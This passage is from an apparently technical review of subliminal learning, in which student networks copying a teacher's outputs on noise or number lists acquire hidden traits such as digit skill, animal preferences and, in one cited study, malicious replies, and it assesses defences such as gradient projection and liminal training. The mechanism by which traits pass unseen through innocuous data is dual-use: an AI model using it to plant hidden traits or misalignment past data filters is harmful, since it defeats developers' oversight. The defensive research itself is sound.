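The main values of χ, 0.11 and 0.73, come from only 16 digit images, or 160 digit outputs. The gradients of these outputs can span at most 30% of the dimensions of the quantum network's weight space and 5% of the narrow classifier's, so the small sample favours the quantum network. Zhang and Chen therefore repeated the calculation for these two networks with all 5,000 images that the students copied. Both values rose and were close to the observed transfer. Some of this agreement may be luck, because χ describes a small shift in the swap objective, while transfer is measured by counting images that end up on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and the narrow classifier's figures have large standard errors.

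In the calculation with all 5,000 images, V, the visible part of the displacement D, is 0.56 times as long as D in the narrow classifier and 0.67 times as long in the quantum network, yet χ is about twice as high in the quantum network. The relative length of V is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular trait will transfer.

A comparison of three architectures can show that χ and transfer sometimes go together, but not that χ predicts transfer in general, because two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. The comparison also cannot identify which feature of the quantum network matters. Zhang and Chen suggest that its entangling gates spread every change across all the outputs, so a change made for the clothing task also affects the digit outputs.

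A simpler possible explanation is the number of weights that the two tasks share. In the smaller convolutional network, only 50 of the 390 weights lie below the output layer. Each of the others feeds only the digit outputs or only the clothing outputs, and changes to the clothing weights don't affect the digit outputs. In the narrow classifier, 3,140 of the 3,240 weights lie below the output layer, and the quantum network has no separate output layer. Ranking the networks by their proportion of shared weights gives the same order as ranking them by χ. The quantum and classical networks also differed in learning rate and number of epochs. All the students trained with Adam, so P D only approximates where they ended.

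Changing the copied outputs also changed χ. When students instead copied six auxiliary outputs on noise, Zhang and Chen measured a χ of 0.93 for a classifier with 128 hidden neurons and 1.00 for a quantum network. The classifier's high χ is probably not due to its greater width, since χ fell as width increased in the clothing experiment.

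## How the choice of outputs and inputs limits transfer

The kernel formula from the previous section also applies to the digit experiment, where copying one set of outputs improves the student on another set. Li and colleagues factor that kernel into one part for each output head and one for the hidden layers the heads share. From these factors, we can see how the choice of outputs and inputs can limit transfer.

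### The kernel between two heads

Let g(x) now stand for the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for an input x. Leaving out biases, the class outputs are W_z g(x) and the auxiliary outputs are W_h g(x), where W_z is the class head and W_h is the auxiliary head. Let J_g(x) be the table of derivatives of g(x) with respect to the weights of the hidden layers. The class outputs then have derivatives W_z J_g(x), and the auxiliary outputs have derivatives W_h J_g(x). Each head's own weights affect only that head's outputs, so they add nothing to the kernel between the two. For the class outputs on a digit x and the auxiliary outputs on a noise image u, the kernel is

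M = W_z K_g W_h^T, with K_g = J_g(x) J_g(u)^T

K_g describes how a step that changes the hidden representation of u also changes that of x. In Kitkana and Arora's network, K_g is a 256 × 256 matrix, while M is 10 × 3.

When the student takes a step on u, its class outputs for x change by η M times the gap between the teacher's and its own auxiliary outputs. To find this gap, suppose that the teacher took a single step on x, and let e be the gradient of its loss with respect to its class outputs. The teacher's step changed its auxiliary outputs for u by −η_T M^T e, because the same kernel links the two heads in both directions. The student's class outputs for x therefore change by

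−η η_T M M^T e, where M M^T = W_z K_g W_h^T W_h K_g^T W_z^T

For any list of numbers v, the product v^T M M^T v equals ‖M^T v‖², which cannot be negative. A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semi-definite. Setting v = e gives the earlier guarantee that, to first order, the student's step never raises the teacher's loss on x.

If the auxiliary head has m outputs, the middle matrix in the factorization, W_h^T W_h, has rank at most m, so it passes on at most m independent directions of the hidden representation. M M^T therefore also has rank at most m.

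If this account is right, the student learns about digits only through its hidden layers. Li and colleagues tested this in a network with 20 auxiliary outputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The student classified 75.16% of digits correctly when it trained normally and 73.11% when both heads stayed fixed, so changes in the hidden layer alone produce nearly the whole effect. When only the auxiliary head could change, the student necessarily scored the same 8.37% as before training, because the class outputs do not depend on that head.

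But adjusting the biases alone is not enough. When Blank and colleagues froze the weight matrices and trained only the biases, their student stayed near 10%, whereas normal training took it above 50%.

### How one output can teach ten classes

With a single auxiliary output, M is a single column, so a step on one noise image can move the ten class outputs for x only along one line. Different noise images can give different columns, so steps on many images can together move the outputs in more than one direction.

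The hidden neurons in Li and colleagues' network use the ReLU activation, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. K_g is a diagonal matrix, where a neuron's entry is x·u + 1 if the neuron is active (above zero) for both x and u, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are only two hidden neurons, both active for x, the two class outputs are their values g1 and g2, and the one auxiliary output is g1 + g2. Training on a noise image that activates both neurons changes the two class outputs equally, so it doesn't help separate the classes. Training on a noise image that activates only the first neuron changes only the first class output. With both images, the student can adjust each class output independently.

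For a batch, the matrices M M^T for each noise image add up. The rank of the sum can reach m times the number of images, up to the number of classes. So in principle, many noise images can make up for a small number of outputs.

Brockers and colleagues varied both quantities in the digit experiment. With one auxiliary output, student accuracy rose to about 83% as the number of noise images per epoch increased, then declined as more were added. Extra examples can worsen a particular trait even under linearized training, as the previous section showed.

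With 1,000 noise images per epoch, adding auxiliary outputs improved accuracy only up to about 29%, though the sweep continued to several thousand outputs. Two limits could contribute to this plateau. The hidden representation has 256 dimensions, so adding outputs beyond 256 cannot raise the rank of W_h^T W_h. Training was probably also very short. The standard batch in these experiments holds 1,000 images, so unless Brockers and colleagues used smaller batches here, the student took only five steps, one per epoch, compared with 300 in their standard set-up. At their learning rate of 0.001, five Adam steps can move a weight by only about 0.005. They attribute the plateau to a noisy gradient, but their sweep changes the number of images and the number of steps together. Training for longer on the same 1,000 images would show which of the two matters.

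Li and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary outputs from 1 to 100. Accuracy rose steeply at first, levelled off between five and ten outputs, and reached about 83% at best. They conclude that recognizing digits takes only a few directions of the hidden representation. The plateau could also arise because M M^T is a ten-by-ten matrix, so its rank would stop growing at ten outputs whatever the hidden representation looked like. A task with more classes would help separate the two explanations.

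The loss also affects how many independent signals the outputs supply. Li and colleagues ran the sweep once with squared error and once with KL divergence between softmax probabilities. Softmax turns a single output into a probability of 1 whatever its value, so a student with one auxiliary output learns nothing under KL divergence. More generally, adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so m outputs supply only m − 1 independent signals. The three auxiliary outputs in Kitkana and Arora's experiment therefore supply two. Brockers and colleagues could get 83% from a single output because they used squared error.

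### Noise images and real digits

The inputs enter the formula through K_g. Li and colleagues compared five kinds of input with the same network and 20 auxiliary outputs. Uniform and Gaussian noise gave the highest accuracy, and real digit images gave less. A single constant image and digits with shuffled pixels did even worse or failed. Even the students trained on real digits saw no labels and copied only the auxiliary outputs.

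Li and colleagues explain the order by comparing noise to a broadband signal. In their account, noise excites all directions of the hidden representation, while structured images excite few and leave the kernel near zero in the others. The overall size of the kernel cannot explain noise's advantage, because K_g in their network grows with x·u, which is typically large and positive for two images of digits but varies around zero for a digit and a noise image. Madl's tests also count against an explanation based on size, since the length of the first step did not predict accuracy.

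A more plausible reason is that digit images resemble one another, so their gradients point in similar directions. J^T J then has many small eigenvalues, and the student learns slowly along the corresponding eigenvectors. If so, part of the disadvantage should disappear with longer training. The comparison did not test this, because it stopped at a fixed point in training.

Noise is not the best input for every network, either. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) trained 20 copies of a network on separate shares of a dataset. Each copy then produced outputs for random images, a central copy trained to match the averaged outputs, and the cycle repeated for up to 200 rounds. The central copy matched both the class outputs and three auxiliary outputs, so this is a looser test of subliminal learning than the digit experiment, but it allows a direct comparison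 of inputs. The random images had independent pixels, blurred pixels, or "Fourier" patterns, in which coarse structure dominates fine detail. The table gives the central copy's accuracy at the largest number of random images tested for each network, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Network and task | Random images per round | Independent pixels | Blurred | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
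| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 32,768 | 96.7 ± 0.2% | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.5 ± 0.8% |
| Convolutional (LeNet5), MNIST digits | 8,192 | 52.8 ± 40.2% | 93.7 ± 0.4% | 92.7 ± 2.0% |
| Convolutional (ResNet9), CIFAR-10 photographs | 65,536 | 18.0 ± 0.8% | 63.0 ± 1.2% | 62.1 ± 1.2% |

The first two networks learned the same digits, so the change of architecture reversed the order. Brockers and colleagues found a similar result with a convolutional student, which learned more from smooth random patterns than from independent pixels.

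A convolutional network applies small filters across the whole image, and such a filter responds to independent pixels in much the same way everywhere. Fenoglio and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They averaged ResNet9's class probabilities over 32,768 random images and calculated the entropy of the result, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Images with independent pixels gave 53% of the maximum and blurred images gave 92%, so the network assigned the independent-pixel images mostly to a few classes. Although independent pixels are the most varied of the three inputs as images, they produce the least varied response in this network. The student benefits from variety in the gradients of the copied outputs, which depends on the network as well as the images.

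### Numbers, word lists and medical questions

To test the broadband idea on a language model, Li and colleagues kept the cat-loving teacher and the training procedure from the number experiment and changed only the prompts. One set contained requests to continue a list of numbers. In another, which they call gibberish, each prompt was 5 to 12 random English nouns with a request for a short answer. The last set contained factual medical questions.

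| Prompts | Replies naming the cat |
|---|---|
| Number lists | 90.8% |
| Random nouns | 63.1% |
| Medical questions | 34.3% |
| Base model, no training | 3.2% |

The results fall in the order Li and colleagues predicted, but the conditions differ in how often prompts were repeated as well as in their breadth. The 10,000 medical answers came from only 30 questions, so the teacher answered each question more than 300 times on average. The number prompts were far more varied. A student trained on thousands of different medical questions might do much better, which would mean the experiment measured the effect of repetition instead of subject matter.

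The answers also differ. Number answers contain only digits and separators, whereas the other two sets are English prose. Once a medical answer is under way, many of its words are nearly certain, and a prompt about cats can barely change their probabilities. The next number in an arbitrary list is much less certain. It follows from the softmax formula above that a given shift in the outputs changes the probabilities most where they are uncertain. Number answers could therefore carry more of the teacher's preference per token even if all the prompts were equally varied. A fair comparison would match the answers for length and uncertainty and change only the prompts.

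The filter for the two prose sets was also weak. It removed answers containing "cat" or "cats" but would have missed "kitten" or "purr", and the teacher was prompted to imbue its answers with love for the animal. Some of the 63.1% and 34.3% may therefore come from overt references to cats. Such references can't explain why the number lists, which contain no words, had the highest figure, but they make the prose figures poor evidence of subliminal learning. Neither prose set has control students trained on an unprompted teacher's answers.

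### Copying a few hidden dimensions

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the hidden representation a language-model student needs to copy. The last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produces 3,584 values for each token. The student trained to match the teacher on k of these values, chosen at random and then kept fixed, while processing 3,000 number lists that the teacher had written. This amounts to an auxiliary head with k outputs, each reading a single hidden dimension.

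The teacher named the cat in 90.1% of its replies. Students that matched 500 dimensions named it in about 88%, those that matched two to five dimensions in 50% to 63%, and those that matched one in only about 6%. A student can learn so much from two dimensions for the same reason that it can learn ten classes from one auxiliary output. It matches the two dimensions at every token of thousands of lists, and each token constrains its weights differently. The jump between one dimension and two is harder to explain. Li and colleagues ran only two random seeds, so the result may depend on which dimensions they drew.

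This set-up gives the student much more information than the standard number experiment, because the student receives exact values from inside the teacher rather than only the tokens the teacher sampled. The test therefore shows that a few hidden dimensions carry a strong trace of the preference, but it does not measure how much of that trace remains in the teacher's text.

### Whether the vocabulary passes everything on

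Li and colleagues treat a language model's output head W as a very large auxiliary head, with one output per token. A typical vocabulary has 32,000 to more than 128,000 tokens, while the hidden representation has a few thousand dimensions. If the entries of W were independent random numbers, W^T W would be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which scales all directions equally. They conclude from this that the head loses nothing.

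The entries of a trained head are not independent random numbers. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) found that most eigenvalues of GPT-2's token matrix, which is also the model's output head, follow the pattern of a noise matrix, but roughly 10 to 30 are far larger than the rest. At the other end of the range, *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Li and colleagues used, the smallest 5% of the head's singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of W^T W) are markedly smaller than the others.

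Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found that the smallest 5% of the eigenvalues in ten models averaged 0.31 to 0.41 of the overall mean. In a random matrix the size of Llama-3.1-8B's head, hardly any eigenvalue would fall below about two thirds of the mean. Two Qwen3 models also had two or three eigenvalues close to zero.

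These departures weaken the claim less than they might seem to. Under linearized training, the student takes three times as long to learn a direction with a third of the average eigenvalue, but it still learns it. In practice, it fails to learn only the few directions whose eigenvalues are near zero. The large eigenvalues may matter more, because they limit the learning rate.

More seriously, W^T W is the wrong matrix for a student that matches probabilities. With softmax, the middle factor is W^T F W, where the Fisher matrix F gives almost no weight to implausible tokens. If only ten tokens are plausible at some point in a text, this factor has an effective rank of at most nine, whether the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens or 128,000. At each position, the language model is then much like a digit classifier with ten auxiliary outputs, and it depends on learning from many different positions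 just as the classifier depends on many different inputs.

F also changes which directions matter. Xu shifted the final hidden state along the directions with the smallest singular values, and by equal distances in random directions. The shifts along the small-singular-value directions moved the outputs less but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average, because the most plausible tokens differ from one another along those directions. Hu and colleagues had treated the same directions as negligible for prediction, but when Xu repeated their removal on Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the most probable token more often than random removals of equal length did. A part of the teacher's signal that is weak as measured by W^T W can therefore still affect the probabilities substantially.

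The head also limits the training signal that reaches the hidden layers. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, found that in several families of language models, the head removes 95% to 99% of the output gradient's norm. This gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary, but the head can pass back only as many independent directions as the hidden representation has dimensions. They measured this reduction on ordinary text, where the target is the actual next token.

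Imitation need not lose as much of the gradient. If teacher and student have the same head and the student matches the teacher's raw outputs with squared error, the gap between their outputs is W times the gap between their hidden representations, so it lies entirely within the directions that the head can return. Students trained on sampled tokens are closer to Godey and Artzi's case because each target is a single token, and much of the gradient they lose may be sampling noise. A shorter gradient also does not necessarily mean worse learning. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) removed further directions from the gradient entering the hidden layers, left the head's own training unchanged, and did not find that the gradient loss that naturally occurs at the head is harmful.

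## Whether the pull toward the teacher lasts

The cat-preferring student in Li and colleagues' experiment took more than 1,500 imitation steps, but the theorem covers only the first. Under linearized training, the later steps never move the student away from the teacher either. This guarantee can fail in a real network, so only measurement can show whether the pull lasts.

### What a fixed Jacobian guarantees

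Write r for the student's remaining gap to the teacher's weights, D − s, where s is the student's displacement so far. Let J_b contain the rows of the Jacobian for the outputs in the next batch. With squared error, the step adds η J_b^T J_b r to s, so the squared distance to the teacher becomes

‖r − η J_b^T J_b r‖² = ‖r‖² − 2η ‖J_b r‖² + η² ‖J_b^T J_b r‖²

The last term is at most η² λ_b ‖J_b r‖², where λ_b is the largest eigenvalue of J_b^T J_b. The squared distance therefore falls by at least

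η (2 − η λ_b) ‖J_b r‖²

which is never negative if η is at most 2/λ_b. If this holds for every batch, the distance never grows, even when every batch consists of fresh noise images. With sampled tokens, it falls only on average, and only while the remaining gap is large compared with the sampling noise.

The loss for a particular trait has no such guarantee. In the earlier two-weight case with D = (3, −1), suppose the trait loss is (w2 + 1)², which is zero at the teacher's weights. The student first copies an output with gradient (1, 1), then one with gradient (1, −1), both with η = 0.5.

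| | Student's displacement | Distance to teacher | Trait loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 3.16 | 1 |
| After the first batch | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 4 |
| After the second batch | (3, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The first step brings the student closer to the teacher but raises the trait loss. More generally, suppose the trait loss is quadratic and lowest at the teacher's weights, with A as its matrix of second derivatives. The loss then falls fastest along A r, while the student moves along J_b^T J_b r. Each direction lies within 90 degrees of r, but the angle between them can exceed 90 degrees.

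Such a loss is at most half the largest eigenvalue of A times the squared distance. In the example, this bound falls from 10 to 8 to 0. A trait can therefore get worse for a while, but not indefinitely if the student keeps approaching the teacher.

### When the Jacobian changes

In a real network, the teacher's and student's outputs differ by J̄ r, where J̄ is the average Jacobian along the straight line from the student's weights to the teacher's. The student's step uses J, the Jacobian at the student's current weights. The inner product of the step with r is therefore η (J r)·(J̄ r), which can be negative because J r and J̄ r are different vectors.

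A student can start moving away from its teacher partway through training. Suppose the network a·b·x starts at a = b = 1 and the teacher has ended at a = 0.1, b = 1.6, so that its output is 0.16x. With a small learning rate, the student lowers both weights equally. The distance between the student's weights and the teacher's falls from 1.08 to 1.06 by the time the student reaches a = b = 0.85, then grows. The student matches the teacher's output at a = b = 0.4, where the distance is 1.24, larger than at the start even though the imitation loss fell at every step.

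Zhang and Chen expect the pull to last if the Jacobian changes little along the student's path and the remaining output gap keeps pointing toward the same displacement. These conditions become less likely to hold as the teacher moves farther from the start.

Li and colleagues argue that part of the pull survives anyway. They follow the student's class outputs for one digit x while it trains on a noise image u, and they write D as the sum of all the teacher's training steps. Let M be the kernel between the class outputs for x and the auxiliary outputs for u, now computed at the student's current weights. Let e_t be the gradient of the teacher's loss on x with respect to its class outputs at teacher step t. The student's class outputs for x then change by

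−η η_T (M M^T Σ e_t + drift + interference)

The sum runs over the teacher's steps on x itself. The first term treats those steps as if the teacher's Jacobian had equaled the student's current one, and the drift term corrects for the difference. The interference term contains the teacher's steps on all other images. M M^T stays positive semi-definite however far the weights move. Li and colleagues accept that drift and interference may be larger than the positive term on any one step. They treat both as zero-mean noise that cancels over many steps while the positive term accumulates.

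That assumption is doubtful. The teacher never trained on the test digits, so the positive term is zero for them. Li and colleagues' student still classified 75% of them correctly, so all of that transfer must have come through the interference that was assumed to be noise. It probably came from the teacher's steps on other images of the same digit, whose gradients resemble those of x. The interference also doesn't vary randomly from one student step to the next. The teacher has finished training, so D is the same at every step, and averaging over noise images need not give zero.

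The formula also uses the teacher's whole displacement D where it should use the student's remaining gap, D − s. Under linearized training, the student stops moving once it matches the imitated outputs, but the formula's positive term is still as large as it was at the start. The missing term in s has by then grown enough to cancel the other terms, so it systematically opposes the pull toward the teacher.

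Liu and colleagues avoid the assumption. They split a language-model student's movement along a trait direction into a signal from the training samples and a remainder, which includes the effects of Adam and of the changing Jacobian. They prove only that the movement is positive if the signal exceeds the size of the remainder, and they add that the remainder may systematically offset the signal late in training.

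Whether the signal dominates then has to be tested. Across four settings, the trait prompt's effect on a sample's probability correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the trait shift from one training step on that sample. The researchers also sorted the samples by this effect, divided them into ten groups and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average effect correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with its student's trait shift. These higher correlations fit a weak pull that accumulates, but averaging over hundreds of samples would raise the correlation even without accumulation. Each is also based on only ten students.

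### Alignment during training

Kitkana and Arora measured the pull directly in the digit experiment. At each step they computed the imitation gradient on the current batch of noise images and the trait gradient, both at the student's current weights. The trait gradient is the gradient of the classification loss on 10,000 labelled digits that the teacher had not trained on. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small plain gradient step on the noise also lowers the classification loss.

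Over the 100 runs, the inner product was positive on 78.1% of steps. The mean cosine was 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Alignment was highest early in training, when the classification loss also fell fastest.

The mean cosine is about four times 0.0019, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in the space of the network's weights (1/√n for n = 270,093 weights). This comparison is rough because gradients are not random directions. For example, pixels near the edge are black in almost every digit, so the weights attached to them have almost no trait gradient, while noise images give them a substantial imitation gradient. Gradients also tend to concentrate in few directions, which makes larger cosines more likely by chance.

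The share of positive steps supports the same conclusion. If the cosines followed a normal distribution with mean 0.0075, a standard deviation of about 0.01 would make 78% of them positive. That standard deviation is five times the chance scale, so a cosine of 0.0075 on a single step would be unremarkable, but it is notable that the cosines stay mostly positive over hundreds of steps.

Students with different starting weights provide a better baseline, because their gradients are real. Li and colleagues tracked how far each of 1,500 steps moved the class outputs in the direction that lowers the classification loss. The movement was noisy but consistently positive for a student that shared the teacher's starting weights, and near zero for one that did not.

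Blank and colleagues found a similarly weak but consistent signal in language models. They compared gradients on number lists from a cat-prompted teacher with gradients on lists from an unprompted one. The difference had a small component along the direction in which the prompt shifts the model's activations. Over the first 1,000 steps with Adam, the student's activations shifted more and more in that direction.

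With plain SGD, a small fraction of the weights had gradients so large that they outweighed this component at every step. Transfer occurred once Blank and colleagues froze the tenth of the weights that Adam scales down most and gave all the others the same learning rate. A persistent pull may therefore have no visible effect if the rest of each step is too large.

### Removing the trait component

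To test whether the weak alignment causes transfer, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Let g be the imitation gradient and t the trait gradient. Whenever g·t was positive, they replaced g with

g − (g·t / ‖t‖²) t

which is perpendicular to t. When g·t was negative, they left g alone. Accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, about the level of guessing, while the imitation loss followed the same curve as before. The geometry explains why imitation did not suffer. The correction reduces first-order progress on the imitation loss by a fraction equal to the squared cosine, which is about 0.006% for a cosine of 0.0075.

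The corrected students matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs as well as the ordinary students did but did not learn to classify digits, so a student can imitate the teacher well without acquiring the trait. The removed component is, by definition, the only part of a plain gradient step that can lower the classification loss to first order. The experiment therefore shows that first-order effects, rather than the curvature of the loss, produce most of the transfer in this network.

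However, the correction removed the component only when it would have helped classification. The corrected students' classification loss rose markedly during training, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the harmful components it left in. Removing the component regardless of its sign would be a cleaner test.

The method is limited as a defence because computing t requires labelled digits, and the developer must already have decided to look at digit classification. A developer who does not know which trait the teacher has cannot compute the gradient to remove.

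Liu and colleagues applied a similar correction to language models, with the same requirement. For each trait, they computed a score from the student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Before each update, they used the score's gradient to predict the score after the update. If the prediction fell outside a narrow band around the starting value, they made the smallest change to the update that would bring the prediction back inside. This correction limits both increases and decreases in the score, and it applies to the optimizer's actual update instead of the raw gradient.

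They tested ten combinations of model and animal. In four of them, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the preference for the animal by at least five percentage points on average. For those four, the table gives the share of replies that name the animal, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Model and animal | Ordinary fine-tuning | Corrected updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 15.4 ± 11.1% | 0.3 ± 0.2% |
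| Qwen, tiger | 22.3 ± 15.7% | 3.1 ± 1.1% |
| Qwen, whale | 26.6 ± 38.4% | 0.03 ± 0.01% |
| Llama, owl | 17.8 ± 22.5% | 1.5 ± 0.4% |

The ordinary results vary so much between seeds that the size of the reduction is uncertain, but the corrected students' averages are low in all four cases.

### Liminal training

Liminal training is a defence that works without knowledge of the trait. It penalizes the KL divergence between the student's and the base model's outputs on the training data. The penalty has full weight during the first epoch and then declines linearly to zero.

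In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora applied the penalty to the auxiliary outputs, but it barely worked, lowering average accuracy only from 55.28% to 48.97%. The penalty reduced alignment in the first epoch and slowed the fall in classification loss, but the loss then fell faster as the penalty faded.

Linearized training predicts this pattern. With squared error and a penalty of weight λ, the student moves along

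J^T J (D − s) − λ J^T J s = (1 + λ) J^T J (D/(1 + λ) − s)

With the penalty, the student behaves as if the teacher had moved in the same direction but only 1/(1 + λ) times as far, or half as far for λ = 1. Once λ reaches zero, the target is D again, and with enough further training the student ends at P D, as it would have without the penalty. The penalty has no effect on the first step, when s is zero.

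Reports on language models are much more favourable. *Liminal Training* (2025) introduced the method after finding that two small Qwen2.5 models acquired the trait in a sharp spike within the first 10 to 20 steps. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested the method on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They measured the probability that a reply to a question about favourite animals begins with the teacher's animal.

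After ordinary fine-tuning on number lists, this probability was on average 3.0 percentage points higher than in the base model. With liminal training, the increase was 0.2 points. When the teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the increases were 3.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 points with liminal training. Liminal training kept nearly all of the intended benefit, since accuracy on such problems rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

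Part of the contrast with the digit experiment may come from the measurements. Yanagisawa and colleagues average the probability over checkpoints throughout training, because it often spikes and then reverses. A delay alone would lower this average but not the final accuracy that Kitkana and Arora measure. A word's probability also changes steeply with the outputs. If a shift in log-odds raises it from 0.1% to 9%, half that shift raises it only to about 1%. A digit classifier that has moved half as far may still give the correct class the highest output.

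In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French, then asked it unrelated questions in English. Averaged over training, ordinary students answered in French 74.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the base model. When the penalty applied only during the first of three epochs, the figure was 7.3%. Delay cannot account for this result. The ordinary students had passed 90% within 100 steps, so under linearized training the penalized students should have learned much of the habit in the two epochs without a penalty. The early steps seem to have had a lasting influence on which solution the student reached. This was not subliminal learning, though, because the French was visible in the training data and the teacher was a different model from the student.

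Yanagisawa and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, and they could not test the method on misalignment because their students did not reliably acquire it. Liu and colleagues did transfer misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but a KL penalty was much less effective there. With a coefficient of 1, the penalty reduced malicious replies from 29.6% to 20.1% and lowered accuracy on the number lists by 3.5 points. A coefficient of 1.5 reduced malicious replies to 13.6% but lowered accuracy by more than 6 points. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the network's weights can even increase transfer.

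## The teacher's distance from the start and the learning rate

Imitation is guaranteed to move the student toward the teacher only while the Jacobian stays nearly constant. The Jacobian can change because the teacher has moved far from the starting weights or the student takes large steps.

### The term that linearization drops

Write C for the Jacobian at the teacher's weights minus J, the Jacobian at the start. To second order, the teacher's imitated outputs have changed by

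J D + ½ C D

Linearized training keeps the first term and drops the second. With squared error, the student's first step is η J^T times this sum, so its inner product with D is

η (J D)·(J D + ½ C D) ≥ η ‖J D‖ (‖J D‖ − ½ ‖C D‖)

The step therefore points toward the teacher if ½ ‖C D‖ is smaller than ‖J D‖. The linear theory is accurate if ½ ‖C D‖ is much smaller, meaning that the change in the Jacobian has little effect along D compared with the Jacobian itself.

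If the teacher moves twice as far in the same direction, J D doubles but C D quadruples, because C also doubles, so the relative error grows in proportion to the distance. In the network a·b·x, with a = b = 1 and x = 1, raising both weights by 0.1 makes J D 0.2 and C D 0.01, an error of 5%. Raising them by 0.2 makes the terms 0.4 and 0.04, an error of 10%. For the teacher at a = b = −2, the terms are −6 and +9, which is why its student initially moves in the wrong direction.

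No distance from the start is small enough to guarantee the condition for every teacher. If a rises by 0.1 and b falls by 0.1, J D is zero and the whole change in the output, −0.01, comes from the second-order term. The condition fails most easily for teachers that move mainly in directions with little effect on the imitated outputs. But a teacher can violate it without reversing the first step. For the teacher at a = 0.1, b = 1.6 from the previous section, the second-order term (−0.54) is larger in size than the first-order term (−0.3), but both have the same sign.

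Madl's digit classifiers illustrate the prediction's error in a real network. As the teacher moved farther from the start, the part of the measured first step perpendicular to the predicted step grew from about 20% to 57% of the part parallel to it.

### Near and distant teachers

Under linearized training with exact outputs, the student recovers the same fraction of D however long D is. A teacher that has barely moved is still a poor source, most simply because its own trait is weak. If the student trains on sampled tokens, the signal V from the earlier softmax calculation grows with the square of the teacher's distance from the start, while the sampling noise does not. With a teacher half as far away, the student therefore needs about four times as many tokens. Adam can also hide a very small displacement, because its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient and the student's weights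 keep jittering by an amount related to the learning rate.

A teacher far from the student's starting weights produces a large gap between their outputs, but reducing that gap may no longer move the student toward the teacher's weights, as with the teacher at a = b = −2.

### Varying the teacher's learning rate

Zhang and Chen looked for this trade-off by varying the teacher's learning rate in the digit experiment. They used a classical network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and their simulated quantum network, each with six auxiliary outputs. Each teacher trained for three epochs on 5,000 labelled digits in batches of 64, about 235 steps. Each student trained for ten epochs on 200 fresh batches of noise per epoch. They kept the student's learning rate at 0.0003 for the classical network and 0.003 for the quantum one, and ran five seeds per setting.

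In both networks, student accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the start. The ratio of student accuracy to teacher accuracy stayed close to 1 except at the largest distances, where it dropped. Zhang and Chen attribute the rise to a stronger signal from the teacher and the fall to the breakdown of linearization.

The rise in the student's accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of distance itself. If the ratio of student to teacher accuracy stays level while the student improves, the simplest explanation is that the teacher has become better at digits. The ratio also corrects only roughly for the teacher's skill, because a student that guesses still gets 10% right and would score 0.5 against a teacher with 20% accuracy. Subtracting the 10% from both accuracies before dividing would give a fairer measure.

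The fall may also have occurred because some students had too few steps to move as far as their teachers had. Adam moves a weight by at most roughly its learning rate per step, so each of the classical student's weights could move by at most about 0.6 over 2,000 steps. A teacher with a learning rate above about 0.0025 could have moved its weights further than that in 235 steps. This explanation applies only if the sweep included such teachers.

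Zhang and Chen ran a similar sweep in their clothing experiment. In a classical network with two hidden layers, distant teachers still swapped the trouser and sandal labels reliably, but their students stopped doing so, so the students' failure can't be explained by a loss of skill in the teachers. The visible share of the trait, as measured by the susceptibility χ, had also become small. Since χ comes from the linear theory, a perfectly linear student would have failed with these teachers too. Changing the learning rate evidently changed the direction of D as well as its length. The quantum students followed their teachers over a wide range and failed only at extreme distances.

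A cleaner test would multiply one trained teacher's displacement by a series of factors, changing its distance but not its direction. Measuring each rescaled teacher's accuracy would account for differences in skill. The length of D is hard to compare across networks. When Zhang and Chen increased the quantum network's depth from two to six layers, D grew longer, mainly because there were more weights, but the accuracy ratio stayed between 0.95 and 0.97.

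### The student's learning rate

Under linearized training with squared error, each step multiplies the student's remaining gap along an eigenvector of J^T J by 1 − ηλ. The gap shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

η < 2/λ_max

When the learning rate is between 1/λ_max and 2/λ_max, the student overshoots along the steepest direction but ends each step closer to the teacher. Above 2/λ_max, it overshoots by more at every step. In the two-weight case with D = (3, −1), where this limit is 1, a learning rate of 1.1 multiplies the output gap by −1.2 at each step, so the gap goes from 2 to −2.4 to 2.88 and keeps growing in size.

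A real network can survive a learning rate above this limit, because its Jacobian can change. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked this out exactly for a network with n hidden neurons and no activation function. Its output on a single example is f = u·v/√n, where u and v are its two lists of weights, and the target is zero. Here λ is the squared length of the output's gradient. One step of gradient descent gives

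new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

When n is large and f is moderate, the terms divided by n are negligible, λ stays fixed, and the network behaves linearly. If η is between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output error grows until f²/n is no longer small. By the second equation, λ then falls below 2/η, and the error shrinks to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this range the catapult phase. If η is above 4/λ, training diverges.

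For example, let n = 1,000, f = 1, λ = 2 and η = 1.5. The error roughly doubles at each of the first few steps and reaches about 19 after five. Meanwhile λ falls, eventually to about 0.12, and the error shrinks toward zero.

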